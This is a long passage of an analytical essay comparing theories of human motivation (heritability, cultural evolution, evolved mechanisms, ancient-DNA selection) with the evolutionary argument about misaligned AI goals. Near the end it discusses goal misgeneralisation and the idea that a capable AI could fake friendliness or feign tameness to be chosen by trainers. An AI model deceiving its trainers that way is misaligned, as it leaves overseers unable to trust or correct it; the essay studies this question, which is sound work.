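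Byrnes found the increase in heritability with age unsurprising. People with different inborn rewards will tend to find what suits them, and this takes time. He imagines a girl, Alice, whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but whose sheltered childhood has kept her from hearing any. By adulthood she will probably have come across such ideas and liked them. Pope said he would have guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He added that shard theory doesn't predict any particular figure, which answers Miller but also means that the twin studies can't support the theory.

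Heritability is a poor guide to what is inborn, because it measures how much genes account for differences between people. Almost everyone has genes for ten fingers, and most people with fewer have lost some in accidents, so the heritability of the number of fingers is close to zero. Playing basketball seems to be quite heritable, as another participant in the discussion remarked, but probably because genes affect height. Mathematical ability is heritable too, but Turner doubts that our ancestors were selected for it.

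The figures therefore give little direct support to Tooby and Cosmides, who expect complex adaptations to be nearly universal. A mechanism that everyone has in the same form adds nothing to heritability. Miller's evidence does count against the view that people start with identical rewards and parents shape the rest. If that were true, adopted children would grow up much like the families who raised them, and in most respects they don't.

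Twin studies also miss influences that reach everyone in a society, as a participant in the discussion pointed out. Twins in the same country usually grow up with the same laws and similar schools. If nearly everyone there learns that slavery is wrong, opinions about it will vary too little for a twin study to detect the influence of that teaching, even if people a few centuries earlier, with much the same genes, thought slavery was acceptable.

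## Human values as products of cultural evolution

Opinions about slavery changed within a few centuries, far too fast for changes in people's genes to explain. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson think many human values change through culture. They set out their theory in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), and Boyd's former student Joseph Henrich has done much to develop and test it. By culture they mean information that people acquire from one another, for example by teaching or imitation, and that affects what they do. It includes values as well as skills and beliefs.

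Culture in this sense has the three ingredients of Darwin's theory. People's values vary, other people learn those values from them, and some values spread at the expense of others. A value spreads when people tend to adopt it from those who hold it, which may have little to do with how many children its holders have. If Boyd and Richerson are right, people can come to want things that never correlated with reproduction, and the correlates claim is false for those things.

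Boyd and Richerson still give natural selection a large part, because they think it made people able and eager to learn from others. Copying saves people the effort of finding things out for themselves, but in 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that this saving isn't enough to make people better off once copying has spread. In his model, some people learn by trial and error and the rest copy someone at random. Copiers do better while they are rare. As they become common, they increasingly copy one another and miss changes in their surroundings, until they do no better than the people who learn for themselves. Boyd and Richerson replied in 1995 that copying does help everyone if people do it selectively, for instance by experimenting when what they copied works badly.

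### Whom people copy

One way to be selective is to copy successful people. A young man who wants to hunt well can see who brings home the most meat, but he can't easily see why. It might be the man's arrowheads, his early start or the prayer he says beforehand, so it is safest to copy all three. Copying this way lets people acquire skills that nobody fully understands, but they also pick up habits and tastes that had nothing to do with the success.

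Children seem to use other people's attention as a sign of who is worth copying. In 2012 Maciej Chudek and colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds two adults. Bystanders had watched one of them for ten seconds and ignored the other. The children's odds of copying the watched adult were more than twice their odds of copying the ignored one. But this was a small choice in a laboratory, and it doesn't show that children adopt lifelong values the same way.

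People also copy the majority. Suppose 60% of a village holds some norm, a shared rule about how to behave. If each young person copies one villager at random, the share will stay at about 60%. If each instead looks at three random villagers and does what at least two of them do, the share will rise to about 65% (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4) in the first generation, 72% in the second and 80% in the third. In a village that started at 40%, the share would fall to 35% and keep falling. Two similar villages can therefore end up with opposite norms, and the children of newcomers will mostly take up the local one.

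These differences make competition between groups possible. A group whose norms help it to cooperate may conquer its neighbours, attract migrants or prompt other groups to imitate it. Biologists usually doubt that genes evolve through this kind of competition, because marriage and migration keep neighbouring groups genetically similar. Adrian Bell and colleagues (2009) estimated that only about 0.5% of genetic variation lies between neighbouring countries, compared with about 8% of the variation in answers to a survey of values. However, countries are much larger than the groups in which most human evolution happened, and people's answers may differ because their circumstances do.

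Conquest alone would spread norms slowly. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used records from New Guinea to estimate how often groups broke up or died out. At those rates, a norm would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to replace a rival. Such competition between groups could help explain the growth of large societies since farming began, but faster changes must come mainly from people copying one another.

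### How a norm of small families can spread

A norm can spread even if it halves its holders' birth rate. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 adults, 100 believe in having two children per couple and 900 believe in having four. Both partners in a couple hold the same norm, and every child grows up to be a parent.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 adults hold a small-family norm and have 100 children, while the other 900 have 1,800. If all the children kept their parents' norm, the small-family norm's share would fall from 10% to about 5% in one generation. But suppose that small families can afford more schooling, and their children become the teachers and officials whom others admire. If those children keep the norm and 60% of the children from large families adopt it from them, its share would instead rise to about 62%.

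| Generation | Adults with the small-family norm | Adults with the large-family norm | Share with the small-family norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 1 | 1,180 | 720 | 62% |
| 2 | 2,044 | 576 | 78% |
| 3 | 2,735 | 461 | 86% |

A couple with four children must pass its norm on to at least two of them, or fewer people will hold it in the next generation. Here the couple passes it on to an average of 1.6. If only 20% of the children from large families switched, the average would be 3.2, and the share of the population holding the small-family norm would settle at 40%.

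Boyd and Richerson explain modern birth rates partly in this way. The same reasoning also accounts for the fast growth of the Amish, a Christian community in North America. Amish couples have six or seven children and limit the children's contact with outsiders, and most of the children stay in the community. The small-family norm may not last, because if people differ genetically in how readily they adopt it, those who resist it will leave more descendants.

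### Learning to like chili

Chili is a simpler case, because its appeal can't be inborn. Capsaicin, the substance that makes chili burn, acts on the nerve endings that detect painful heat. Babies dislike it, and nobody outside the Americas had tasted it before Columbus. Yet hundreds of millions of people in Asia and Africa now find food dull without it.

The psychologist Paul Rozin and his student Deborah Schiller (1980) studied how people come to like chili pepper in a Mexican village and among American students. The village children first got small amounts in the family's food, and nobody rewarded them for eating it. By the age of about five to eight they were adding it themselves. Regular eaters were only slightly less sensitive to the burn than other people, so they had come to enjoy a sensation they used to avoid rather than stopped feeling it.

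The village's dogs and pigs had eaten leftovers with chili in them all their lives. When the researchers offered them a plain cracker and one with hot sauce, almost all chose the plain one. This counts against the idea that people come to like chili just because they eat it with filling food. Rozin had also tried to make rats like chili, by feeding it to them for months and by pairing it with recovery from illness, and had almost entirely failed.

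Rozin concluded that the village children learned to like chili by eating with people who enjoyed it. Two later experiments fit this well. Rozin and a colleague got two captive chimpanzees to prefer crackers with chili, which suggests that close contact with people may help. In 1989 Bennett Galef found that rats became more willing to eat food containing cayenne pepper after meeting another rat that had just eaten some, an effect that months of exposure had not produced.

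Evolved responses probably still play a part in the taste for chili peppers. Rozin suggested that people enjoy the burn because they know it is harmless, much as they enjoy roller coasters. That would make the taste for chili a by-product, like the taste for cheesecake in Pinker's example, but no one could have predicted from human tastes in the Pleistocene that it would be common in India and rare in Norway.

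Some biologists have suggested that spicy cooking spread because it kills bacteria, in which case people would have benefited from the custom without knowing why. Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman (1998) reported that recipes from hotter countries use more spice. Lindell Bromham and colleagues (2021) examined 33,750 recipes from 70 cuisines and found that temperature didn't explain the pattern. Spice use was associated with poverty and poor health more generally.

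### Fairness in fifteen populations

Values about how people treat one another matter more than tastes in food. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reports experiments with 2,148 people in 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya, Fijian villagers, workers in Accra and residents of a town in Missouri.

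The participants played three games with real money, usually one day's local wage. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much of the stake to give to an anonymous stranger from the same community. In the Ultimatum Game, the stranger can reject the offer, and then both get nothing. The third game adds an observer, who can give up some money to punish a low offer. For example, if the stake is $100 and the observer has $50, the observer can pay $10 to make the first player lose $30.

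Henrich's team thought that large societies depend on norms of fairness towards strangers, and that these norms spread along with markets and world religions. They measured market involvement by the share of calories a community bought rather than grew, hunted or fished, which ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100% in Accra and Missouri. On average, communities that bought 20 percentage points more of their food offered about 2 to 3.4 percentage points more of the stake. Followers of Islam or Christianity offered about 6 to 10 points more than other people in the first two games, but no more in the third.

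Together, the two factors predict a difference of 23 percentage points in Dictator Game offers between a society with no market and a local religion and one with a full market and a world religion. That is about as large as the whole range of the populations' average offers, from 26% to 47%. Market involvement alone accounted for 52% of the variation between these averages, but all the measured characteristics together accounted for only 8% to 14% of the variation between individuals.

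People in larger communities were also more willing to pay to punish. In a community of 50, the model predicts that people will most often accept any offer, while in one of 5,000 they will most often punish anything less than an equal split. This makes sense if gossip keeps people honest in a small village but not in a town.

The result for religion is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. The few participants without a world religion lived in only a few places, and the effect disappeared when the analysis controlled for continent. The result for markets survived this control, but it comes from only 15 populations, and people who already treat strangers fairly might find it easier to take up trade.

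Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco (2023) removed some of these doubts by comparing people within the same villages. They tested more than 500 people in 13 villages in Greenland, where some residents earn wages and others live largely by hunting and fishing. Residents involved in the market were less likely to break a rule for money at the expense of an anonymous person. They also treated strangers and fellow villagers alike, while other residents treated fellow villagers better. People weren't randomly assigned to jobs, but comparing them within villages rules out many differences between villages as explanations.

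The Hadza share meat widely in their camps, so these results don't show that they are selfish. Henrich's team used cash and anonymity to bring out the norms people apply to someone with whom they have no relationship. The results count against the view that people in cities are generous to strangers only because Stone Age instincts mistake strangers for relatives or neighbours. If that view were right, small communities should have been at least as generous in these games, but they were less generous.

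### Evoked and transmitted culture

Evolutionary psychologists can accept these findings. H. Clark Barrett, one of the main defenders of evolved modules, was among Henrich's co-authors. Cosmides, Tooby and Barkow (1992), in *Evolutionary Psychology and Conceptual Integration*, expect universal mechanisms to produce varied customs and treat the variation as evidence about how the mechanisms work.

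Tooby and Cosmides distinguish two sources of cultural difference. Transmitted culture consists of ideas and values that people get from others. Evoked culture consists of differences that arise because the same mechanism responds to different conditions. They illustrate evoked culture by imagining every person replaced with a jukebox that contains the same thousands of songs and chooses one according to its location and the time. All the jukeboxes in Rio would play the same song, and those in Beijing would play another. An observer might think the jukeboxes in each city had learned from one another, though none had.

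Food sharing is the standard example. Among the Aché of Paraguay, hunters share meat with the whole band but keep most gathered food within the family. Hunting depends heavily on luck, so sharing meat insures everyone against a bad week. A shortage of gathered food more often reflects a lack of effort. Elizabeth Cashdan (1980) found a similar difference between two San peoples of the Kalahari. The !Kung, whose food supply was very uncertain, shared far more than the //Gana, who had a more reliable one. A single mechanism that makes people generous when luck matters could produce both customs without people learning them from each other.

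Mélusine Boon-Falleur, Nicolas Baumard and Jean-Baptiste André (2024) extend this idea to whole outlooks on life. They argue that having more resources makes it sensible to plan further ahead, take more risks and invest in less urgent goals, such as cooperating with strangers. As societies grow richer, their members should therefore become more trusting and exploratory, even if nobody teaches them to.

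Their argument suggests another explanation for the results from the 15 populations. Individuals might learn from their own buying and selling that dealing fairly with strangers usually benefits them. Henrich's data can't rule this out, because the communities differed in their conditions as well as their norms.

Migrants make a better test because they carry their values into new conditions. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) studied the parking tickets of United Nations diplomats in New York, who for years didn't have to pay them. Diplomats from countries with a lot of corruption left many more tickets unpaid, although none of the diplomats faced penalties. This suggests transmitted culture, although conditions at home might have shaped the diplomats' habits in childhood. Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli (2009) avoided that problem by studying women born in the United States to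 immigrant parents. The women worked more if women in their parents' home country did, and had more children if birth rates there were high. They had never lived in those countries, so conditions there could affect them only through other people.

Tooby and Cosmides also argue that copying needs inborn guidance. They call explanations such as "the child learns its culture through imitation" "too unspecified to qualify as hypotheses or explanations". A girl who watches Susan salt her eggs could conclude that Susan likes salt, that eggs should be white, or that people should shake something over breakfast. To learn the right thing, she has to guess what Susan wants. She also has to care more about some people's example than others', like Buller's girl who learns by imitation.

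This is a strong argument against the view that children copy everything, which Boyd, Richerson and Henrich don't hold. They agree that evolved biases guide copying. The disagreement is about how specific the biases are. A general tendency to admire skilled people and go along with the majority is enough to spread a norm of small families or a taste for chili. It probably couldn't make people indifferent to their children, because much more specific motives would counteract it.

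### Heyes's cognitive gadgets

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further than Boyd and Richerson. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that some mechanisms of thought are themselves culturally inherited. Children who learn to read acquire a reading circuit from their society, not from their genes. Heyes thinks the same is true of imitation, language, understanding other people's minds, and sophisticated strategies for choosing whom to copy. On her account, humans genetically inherit a "starter kit" that includes more tolerance of others and interest in them than other apes have, attention to faces and voices, and unusually powerful general abilities to learn and remember.

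Heyes's test case is imitation. To copy someone sticking out their tongue, a baby has to match what it sees to a movement of its own that it can't see. Heyes thinks babies learn these matches by looking in mirrors, being imitated by adults, and doing things in time with others. For decades the main evidence against this view was that newborns seemed to imitate facial gestures. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 babies four times in their first nine weeks and found no gesture that they reliably copied. Jacqueline Davis and colleagues (2021) combined the published studies and did find an overall effect, but its size depended heavily on which laboratory had done the work.

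Her argument about understanding minds draws on evidence from a sign language that deaf children in Nicaragua began creating in the late 1970s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) found that the first generation of signers, by then adults, had few signs for thinking and knowing. They did worse than younger signers on tests that asked them to predict what someone with a mistaken belief would do. Two years later they had picked up more of these signs from younger people, and they did better. The groups were very small, but the results are what one would expect if people learn part of this ability through conversation.

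The philosophers Aida Roige and Peter Carruthers (2019) replied that Heyes contrasts gadgets with fully formed instincts, which few of her opponents believe in. Most think that children learn such abilities through inborn learning systems specialized for the subject. The Nicaraguan results fit that view too, since a child might have an inborn tendency to explain actions by what people think and still need words to do it well. Evidence that an ability improves with teaching therefore can't show whether Heyes or her opponents are right.

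Heyes's theory is mainly about thinking, and the genetic starter kit she proposes includes many motives. She came closer to discussing values in *Rethinking norm psychology* (2023), which disputes the view that people inherit mechanisms specifically for following and enforcing rules. She thinks that general learning makes people conform, while conversations in childhood teach them to judge and justify behaviour by rules. Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues (2022) tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies. Children in every society objected when another child broke the rules of a game, though how they objected varied between societies. An inborn readiness to enforce rules would explain the common result, but so would the fact that adults everywhere correct children.

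If Heyes is right about copying strategies, people learn rules such as "copy the boat-builder with the largest fleet" from other people, and those rules can change as well. People would then not inherit the rules for choosing whom to copy that Boyd and Richerson rely on, at least in their more deliberate forms.

### Genetic change since farming began

Both camps usually treat human genes as roughly constant over the last few thousand years. Cosmides and colleagues think farming is too recent for people to have evolved complex adaptations to it. They argue that if selection could work that quickly, peoples who have farmed for a long time would have sharply different minds from recent hunter-gatherers, and that they do not.

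Ancient DNA now lets researchers track how gene frequencies changed over time. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East and 6,438 modern people. They looked for gene variants that became steadily more or less common across different times and places, beyond what migration and mixture between populations would produce. They found 479 places in the genome where such selection had almost certainly acted, most of it in the last 10,000 years. The preliminary version, *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA* (Akbari, Barton and colleagues, 2024), covered 8,433 ancient people. No study before these two had reported more than 21 such places.

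In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist Hawks sees this as support for his 2007 proposal that human evolution accelerated as populations grew and people changed their surroundings. He notes that a preliminary study of about 1,800 ancient genomes from East Asia found 40 variants under selection. The number is probably lower because the sample was smaller. Comparable evidence from Africa will be hard to get, because DNA survives poorly in hot climates.

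Selection was strongest on variants that affect immunity, blood and metabolism. Variants with known links to mental and psychiatric traits were no more likely than others to show signs of selection. But many genes influence such traits, each very slightly, so selection on them could be hard to detect one variant at a time. Akbari and colleagues therefore also calculated polygenic scores, which add up the small effects that many variants have on a trait in people alive today.

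Over 10,000 years, the average genetic score for schizophrenia fell by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and the score for smoking fell by about two-thirds. The scores for intelligence tests and years of schooling rose by similar amounts, with most of the change happening more than 2,000 years ago. These shifts depend on hundreds of variants.

It is unclear what the shifts mean for ancient minds. Nobody smoked tobacco in Bronze Age Europe or went to school in the Stone Age, so the variants must have spread because of some other effect, which may have had nothing to do with behaviour. The variants that raise the score for schooling overlap with those that lower the risk of diabetes. Hawks warns that scores calculated from modern people can be poor guides to other populations, including past ones. Dutchen (2026), in *Massive Ancient-DNA Study Reveals Natural Selection Has Accelerated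 in Recent Human Evolution*, likewise reports that researchers don't yet know what made each gene useful.

The typical selected variant had an advantage of about 0.9% per generation. In the simplest model, such a variant needs about 340 generations, or 9,500 years, to go from 5% of the population's gene copies to 50%. At that rate, selection had time to change how common existing variants are, but hardly enough to build a mechanism in which each new part must become common before selection can favour the next. Akbari and colleagues also estimate that selection in a consistent direction caused only about 2% of all the change in gene frequencies.

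So Cosmides and colleagues' claim about complex adaptations still holds, but the popular picture of a mind that stopped evolving in the Stone Age is wrong. Selection since farming began could have made people somewhat more anxious or patient, or less inclined to drink alcohol. One of the genetic variants that spread lowers the risk of alcoholism by making the body turn alcohol into an unpleasant toxin more quickly. It probably made its carriers want to drink less, though it may have spread for another reason.

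Many of these pressures came from culture. The ability to digest milk as an adult spread only where people kept dairy animals. Hawks suggests that social life had similar effects, because people willing to live in large groups and tend animals instead of walking away often left the most descendants. If he is right, customs changed which temperaments selection favoured. He names no genes for this willingness, and studies of ancient DNA have not yet found any.

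## Whether the argument about AI survives

The rival accounts of human motivation affect the three claims in the argument about AI very differently. The existence claim is that selecting for a criterion can produce an agent that does not have that criterion as its goal. The correlates claim is that the agent wants things that used to go along with the criterion. The expectation claim is that developers should expect the same of a trained AI.

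### The three claims under each account

If Tooby and Cosmides are right about the mind, the existence and correlates claims both hold, since people pursue what their specialized mechanisms evolved to secure. But their account does little to support the expectation claim, because the more of these mechanisms the genome supplies, the less a newborn resembles a neural network, which starts training with random weights.

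Only the view that people pursue reproductive success threatens the existence claim, and the Swedish birth records count heavily against that view, at least in rich countries. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Nate Soares, who heads the AI research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, argues against the same view from introspection. He imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with reasoning that would serve your genes better. A person who cared only about spreading their genes would accept, but Soares would refuse, and he expects his readers to feel the same.

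One reader objected that such answers prove nothing, because anyone who said yes today would put other people off and so have fewer children. That may be true of answers given aloud, but people can also consider the offer in private. *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers* defended the opposite view by defining a maximizer as anything that does its best to reach a target. Under this loose definition, a couple who stop at two children could be maximizing their descendants but doing it badly. The essay's writer later deprecated it and admitted to being confused about what a maximizer is.

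If many desires are by-products, the existence claim still holds, but the correlates claim applies only to the older tastes that produced those desires. By-products appear whenever a process keeps or discards whole systems according to their results, so AI training should produce them too.

The view that people learn their values from inborn rewards supports the existence claim in two ways. People don't pursue inclusive fitness, and they don't pursue reward as such either, since most would refuse a brain implant that stimulated reward directly. The second point is more relevant to AI, because developers train networks with rewards rather than breeding them. The correlates claim also holds on this view, but the relevant past is the person's own life.

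The correlates claim fails for some values because of cultural evolution. A liking for chili or a norm of small families can spread even if it never benefited anyone's ancestors. The expectation claim then depends partly on what an AI learns from people and from other AIs.

| Account of motivation | Existence claim | Correlates claim | Expectation claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many evolved mechanisms | Holds | Holds for most desires | Little support, since networks start without such mechanisms |
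| Pursuit of reproductive success | Fails | Nothing to explain | Loses its main example |
| By-products | Holds | Holds only for the underlying tastes | Some mismatch likely, but hard to foresee |
| Values learned from inborn rewards | Holds | Holds within a lifetime | Most support, since training also uses rewards |
| Cultural evolution | Holds | Fails for some values | Depends on what an AI learns from others |

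### Why people lack a goal of fitness

If Tooby and Cosmides were right that a computational system probably couldn't have fitness as a goal, the human case would be a poor guide to AI. Pope, who helped develop shard theory, argues more persuasively that people lack this goal because no ancestral human had the concept of inclusive fitness. Nobody could therefore value it more than anyone else did, and selection can't favour a trait that doesn't vary.

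Evan Hubinger and colleagues had made a related point in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Early humans could not learn from their senses that DNA exists or how their actions affected their fitness, so a genome that gave them fitness as a goal would have had to describe fitness in full. A genome can describe a goal such as finding food or avoiding pain much more briefly, because it can refer to things the senses already detect.

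A critic writing on LessWrong in 2026 went further and called it plainly impossible for genes to specify a creature that will want something as abstract as fitness, whatever its upbringing. Genes set up a brain, which then learns. The equivalent in AI would be to choose a network's design and training settings, then just hope it ended up with the right goals, but developers also adjust the network itself. If genes could not specify a desire for fitness, selection's failure to instil one is very weak evidence about what developers can do.

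This is a strong argument, and today's language models make it stronger. Before developers start rewarding a model for particular behaviour, it has already learned from text to distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones, so training can attach a goal to that concept. Natural selection could not do the same with inclusive fitness, because people had no concept of it until Hamilton introduced it in the 1960s, long after their desires had evolved.

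But our ancestors did have concepts close to fitness. They knew who their children and grandchildren were and could count them. Selection could have made people want living descendants above everything else, yet it made this only one desire among many. The critic suggests that people who were more obsessed with babies might have raised fewer, because they neglected the community and surroundings that kept children alive. Another reader doubted that anyone could measure this, but it is plausible, and it matches Yudkowsky's view that a single goal is useless to a creature that can't work out how to reach it. A capable AI could work that out, so a mixture of desires would give it less of an advantage.

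However, a network that can represent what its developers want won't necessarily learn to pursue it, because the network can also represent what the scoring program checks. Wherever the two agree, rewards can't favor one over the other, just as selection couldn't favor a taste for calories over a taste for sweetness before saccharin existed. So the critics are right that people lack a fitness goal partly for reasons that don't apply to AI, but this removes only one obstacle to giving an AI the intended goal.

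### Whether selection was ever for fitness

Sotala, who had warned LessWrong's readers about evolutionary stories, made a different objection in 2023. He argued that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not the goal of selection. His example is a breeder who likes pale moths. In a simplified version, a group of 100 moths has 120 copies of the pale variant of a colour gene and 80 of the dark one. The breeder mates all 36 moths with two pale copies, 36 of the 48 with one, and 8 of the 16 with none. If each mated moth passes on 100 copies, the next generation has 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. Dividing these by the starting numbers gives the pale variant a fitness of 45 and the dark one 32.5.

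The breeder wanted pale moths, and the two numbers measure how much that preference helped the pale variant. It would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. Sotala thinks the same is true when birds do the selecting. In England, selection favoured dark moths when factory soot made them harder for birds to see, then pale moths when the air became cleaner. By the same reasoning, selection in humans favoured caring about children, wanting sex, sexual jealousy and much else, and people still have those goals. He cites a 2022 survey in which 78% of people had children or wanted them.

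Leo Gao, an AI researcher, accepted most of the facts but not the conclusion. He argued that the moths changed to whatever colour helped them survive and breed, so survival and breeding explain the history better than either colour does. Gao also pointed out that nobody claims people have suddenly acquired new drives. The same drives used to lead to many children and now lead to few.

Another reader raised sperm donation. A man can father hundreds of children this way at almost no cost, yet almost none of the men who know this donate. This is awkward for the view that people are still close to what selection favoured. Sotala answered that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so selection never acted on that behaviour. This is correct, but it restates the existence claim.

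Sotala accepts that much. He rejects the stronger claim that people now do things completely divorced from what selection favoured, and that developers should expect an AI to stray just as far. He thinks an AI trained for one constant purpose should stay closer to that purpose than people have stayed to reproduction. But developers rarely train for one purpose. They reward a model for pleasing users, refusing dangerous requests, solving mathematics problems and writing programs that pass tests, so it may acquire a mixture of goals, as people did.

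Soares argues that if an AI valued goodness only as much as people value inclusive fitness, the future would not be very good. People love their children, but he thinks they would still love them if the children moved from biological bodies into silicon ones and had no genomes. A small difference in goals could become a large difference in results as an agent gains power and pushes its goals further.

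The silicon example is weaker than it looks. As the critic from 2026 points out, selection favours the spread of traits, not of DNA molecules as such, and a silicon child might keep its parents' traits. Adoption is a better example, since many people love children who inherited nothing from them. Soares's main point also depends on an AI pursuing its goals much harder than most people pursue theirs. People usually stop when they have enough, so human evolution offers little evidence that an AI would keep going.

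### Traces, accidents and customs

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), stressing how unpredictable the results of training are. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases them as arguing that you can predict little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing that it came from natural selection or from training on data. Hardly anyone could have foreseen people's taste for ice cream and sucralose, for example, or the size of a peacock's tail.

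This differs from the correlates claim. Simple correlates would be good news for developers, who could look for them in advance. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an AI they had trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right-hand corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the AI often went to the corner anyway. The mistake was easy to understand, and training with the cheese in different places would largely prevent it.

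By-products make the situation worse, because an AI's goals could end up bearing little resemblance to anything its training rewarded. Developers couldn't then find the problem just by examining what the training examples had in common.

Byrnes has a thought experiment about this that doesn't rely on natural selection. A designer called Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and sensible inborn drives, such as liking sweet food and disliking injury. She tests them on the savannah, then leaves them alone. Later she finds people who avoid walking under ladders, explore imaginary worlds in video games, and take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

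Ev is much more competent than natural selection, but she is still surprised. Her case resembles AI training more closely than human evolution does, because she chooses the rewards deliberately. But she is surprised partly because she is absent, whereas developers can keep watching and correcting a system. The comparison therefore works best for an AI that acts for long periods without their approval. Byrnes expects such systems to exist eventually.

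By-products may also explain kindness. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares offer a guess about why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and each could use their own brain as a model of someone else's. When they modeled another person's pain, they felt some of it themselves. If that is right, sympathy began as a side effect of a shortcut that an AI can't take, because its "brain" isn't like a human one.

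So the two writers see a reason for pessimism in the idea that kindness is a by-product. If kindness were a general solution to living with others, an AI might arrive at it too, but there is no reason to expect that if it was an accident of primate history. But their story about wincing has the weakness that Smith pointed out in other evolutionary explanations, since nobody can observe how our ancestors predicted one another. They admit that the true story is probably more complicated.

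Culture gives more grounds for hope. Henrich's team found that fairness towards strangers varied with people's involvement in markets and perhaps religion, so some of what people call kindness spreads by learning. A language model learns from the written results of that process. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that culture had its effects only by interacting with human brains, and that even then the outcome depended on chance. They think the abolition of slavery owed a lot to the Christian belief that God made all people, and they aren't sure that humanity would have abolished it otherwise.

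That reply would be stronger if an AI had to live through the same history, but a model can read the arguments against slavery without repeating the centuries that produced them. The more serious difficulty is that a model can understand a value without having it. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a model doesn't have to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. Researchers can test whether a model takes on the values it has learned to describe.

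### What AI training resembles

The dispute over evolved mechanisms affects which comparison with AI training is best. Answering CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes describes evolution as mostly designing a system that then learns within a lifetime. He contrasts this with the view of Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby, who give such learning less weight, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to their view. If the genome supplies most of the content of human desires, then selection made our values and is the natural thing to compare with AI training. If the genome instead supplies rewards and a learner, the better comparison is with what happens to a person after birth.

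Pope argues that training an AI is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, calculates how a small change to each of the network's settings would improve its score, then adjusts them all slightly. This directly changes the system that does the thinking. Natural selection shaped thought only indirectly, by changing genes, which set up a brain that then learned for decades without selection correcting it.

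Pope estimates that a brain updates itself about twice a second, or roughly 1.2 billion times over a 20-year generation, while selection makes one small adjustment to the species. Before culture, almost everything a generation learned died with it. Pope supposes that culture passes on only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, which is still equivalent to about 100,000 updates for every one that selection makes. He uses this to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly, and argues that AI abilities need not grow as suddenly, because developers don't build a learner and then discard nearly all it has learned.

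The numbers are guesses, and a count of updates doesn't measure how much each one achieves. The numbers also bear more on the speed of progress than on values. For values, the important difference is that selection set the rewards and then lost all influence over what each person did with them, whereas developers can intervene at any point in training.

Pope also denies that modern life resembles what happens when a company trains an AI in one setting and releases it in another, because each modern person is a new learner who grows up in the modern world from the start. His point is persuasive for loyalties, hobbies and a taste for coffee. It is less persuasive for the reward a newborn gets from sugar, since selection fixed that response under one set of conditions and it now operates under another.

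In 2022 Pope gave about 60% of the weight of evidence to how people learn their values, 4% to evolution and 36% to other sources, such as economics and experiments with AI. He later moved much of the weight to the experiments. He finds human learning moderately reassuring because people's values usually have a lot in common with what they found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs, for example, would probably not use great power to rid the world of them.

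One reader asked what human learning was supposed to aim at. If the target was the set of things that used to help reproduction, such as food, sex and cooperation, people have hit it rather well. But another reader thought this was because selection had ended up with targets that were easy to hit. Developers can't rely on an easy target if they want an AI to act well in situations nobody foresaw.

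Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of Pope's description but draw the opposite conclusion. They note that natural selection had to fit everything into a small genome, while gradient descent adjusts billions or even trillions of settings directly. In their account, looking friendly helped our ancestors survive, and a few genes that made them truly friendly were a simpler way to achieve this than complete instructions for faking it. Gradient descent has room for such instructions, since it can store huge numbers of conversational patterns without making the system care about anyone.

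This reply is important, but it changes the argument. If the narrowness of the genome helped make people kind, human evolution becomes a fortunate exception rather than a typical case of training that went wrong, and the pessimism depends on claims about neural networks that human history can't confirm. The same large capacity might also let a network learn the full complexity of human values, which a genome could never have held. Only experiments with networks can show which effect is stronger.

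*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a response to the 2025 book, argues that training a model for a task is more like selection by a breeder than like natural selection in the wild. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had used the breeding comparison in 2022. He thought that humans bred by other humans to be friendly and to accept correction would probably stay friendly across the range of abilities that people have now. If the friendliest and cleverest of them ran the programme carefully, he expected it to fail only far beyond that range.

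Selective breeding, unlike natural selection, is guided by a person with an intention. Breeders often get the trait they select for, as when Soviet researchers bred tame foxes. The comparison with AI training breaks down if the AI understands what its trainers are selecting for. A fox can't work out that pretending to be tame will get it chosen, but a sufficiently capable AI might.

Training may also be comparable to cultural transmission. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which is closer to growing up in a society than to evolving in one. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. Pope considered this among the riskier ways to improve AI, because repeated rounds could carry models away from human values. Models that learn from one another could then acquire habits that spread because they are easy to pass on, just as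 a norm of small families can spread among people even though it leaves them with fewer descendants.

The comparisons may also change as the technology does. In reply to CuriousApe11, another reader suggested that evolution might become a better model if future systems do much of their learning while in use. Agents already reason at length and work for hours between updates. This brings their training a little closer to evolution, where selection depends on how a whole life turns out.

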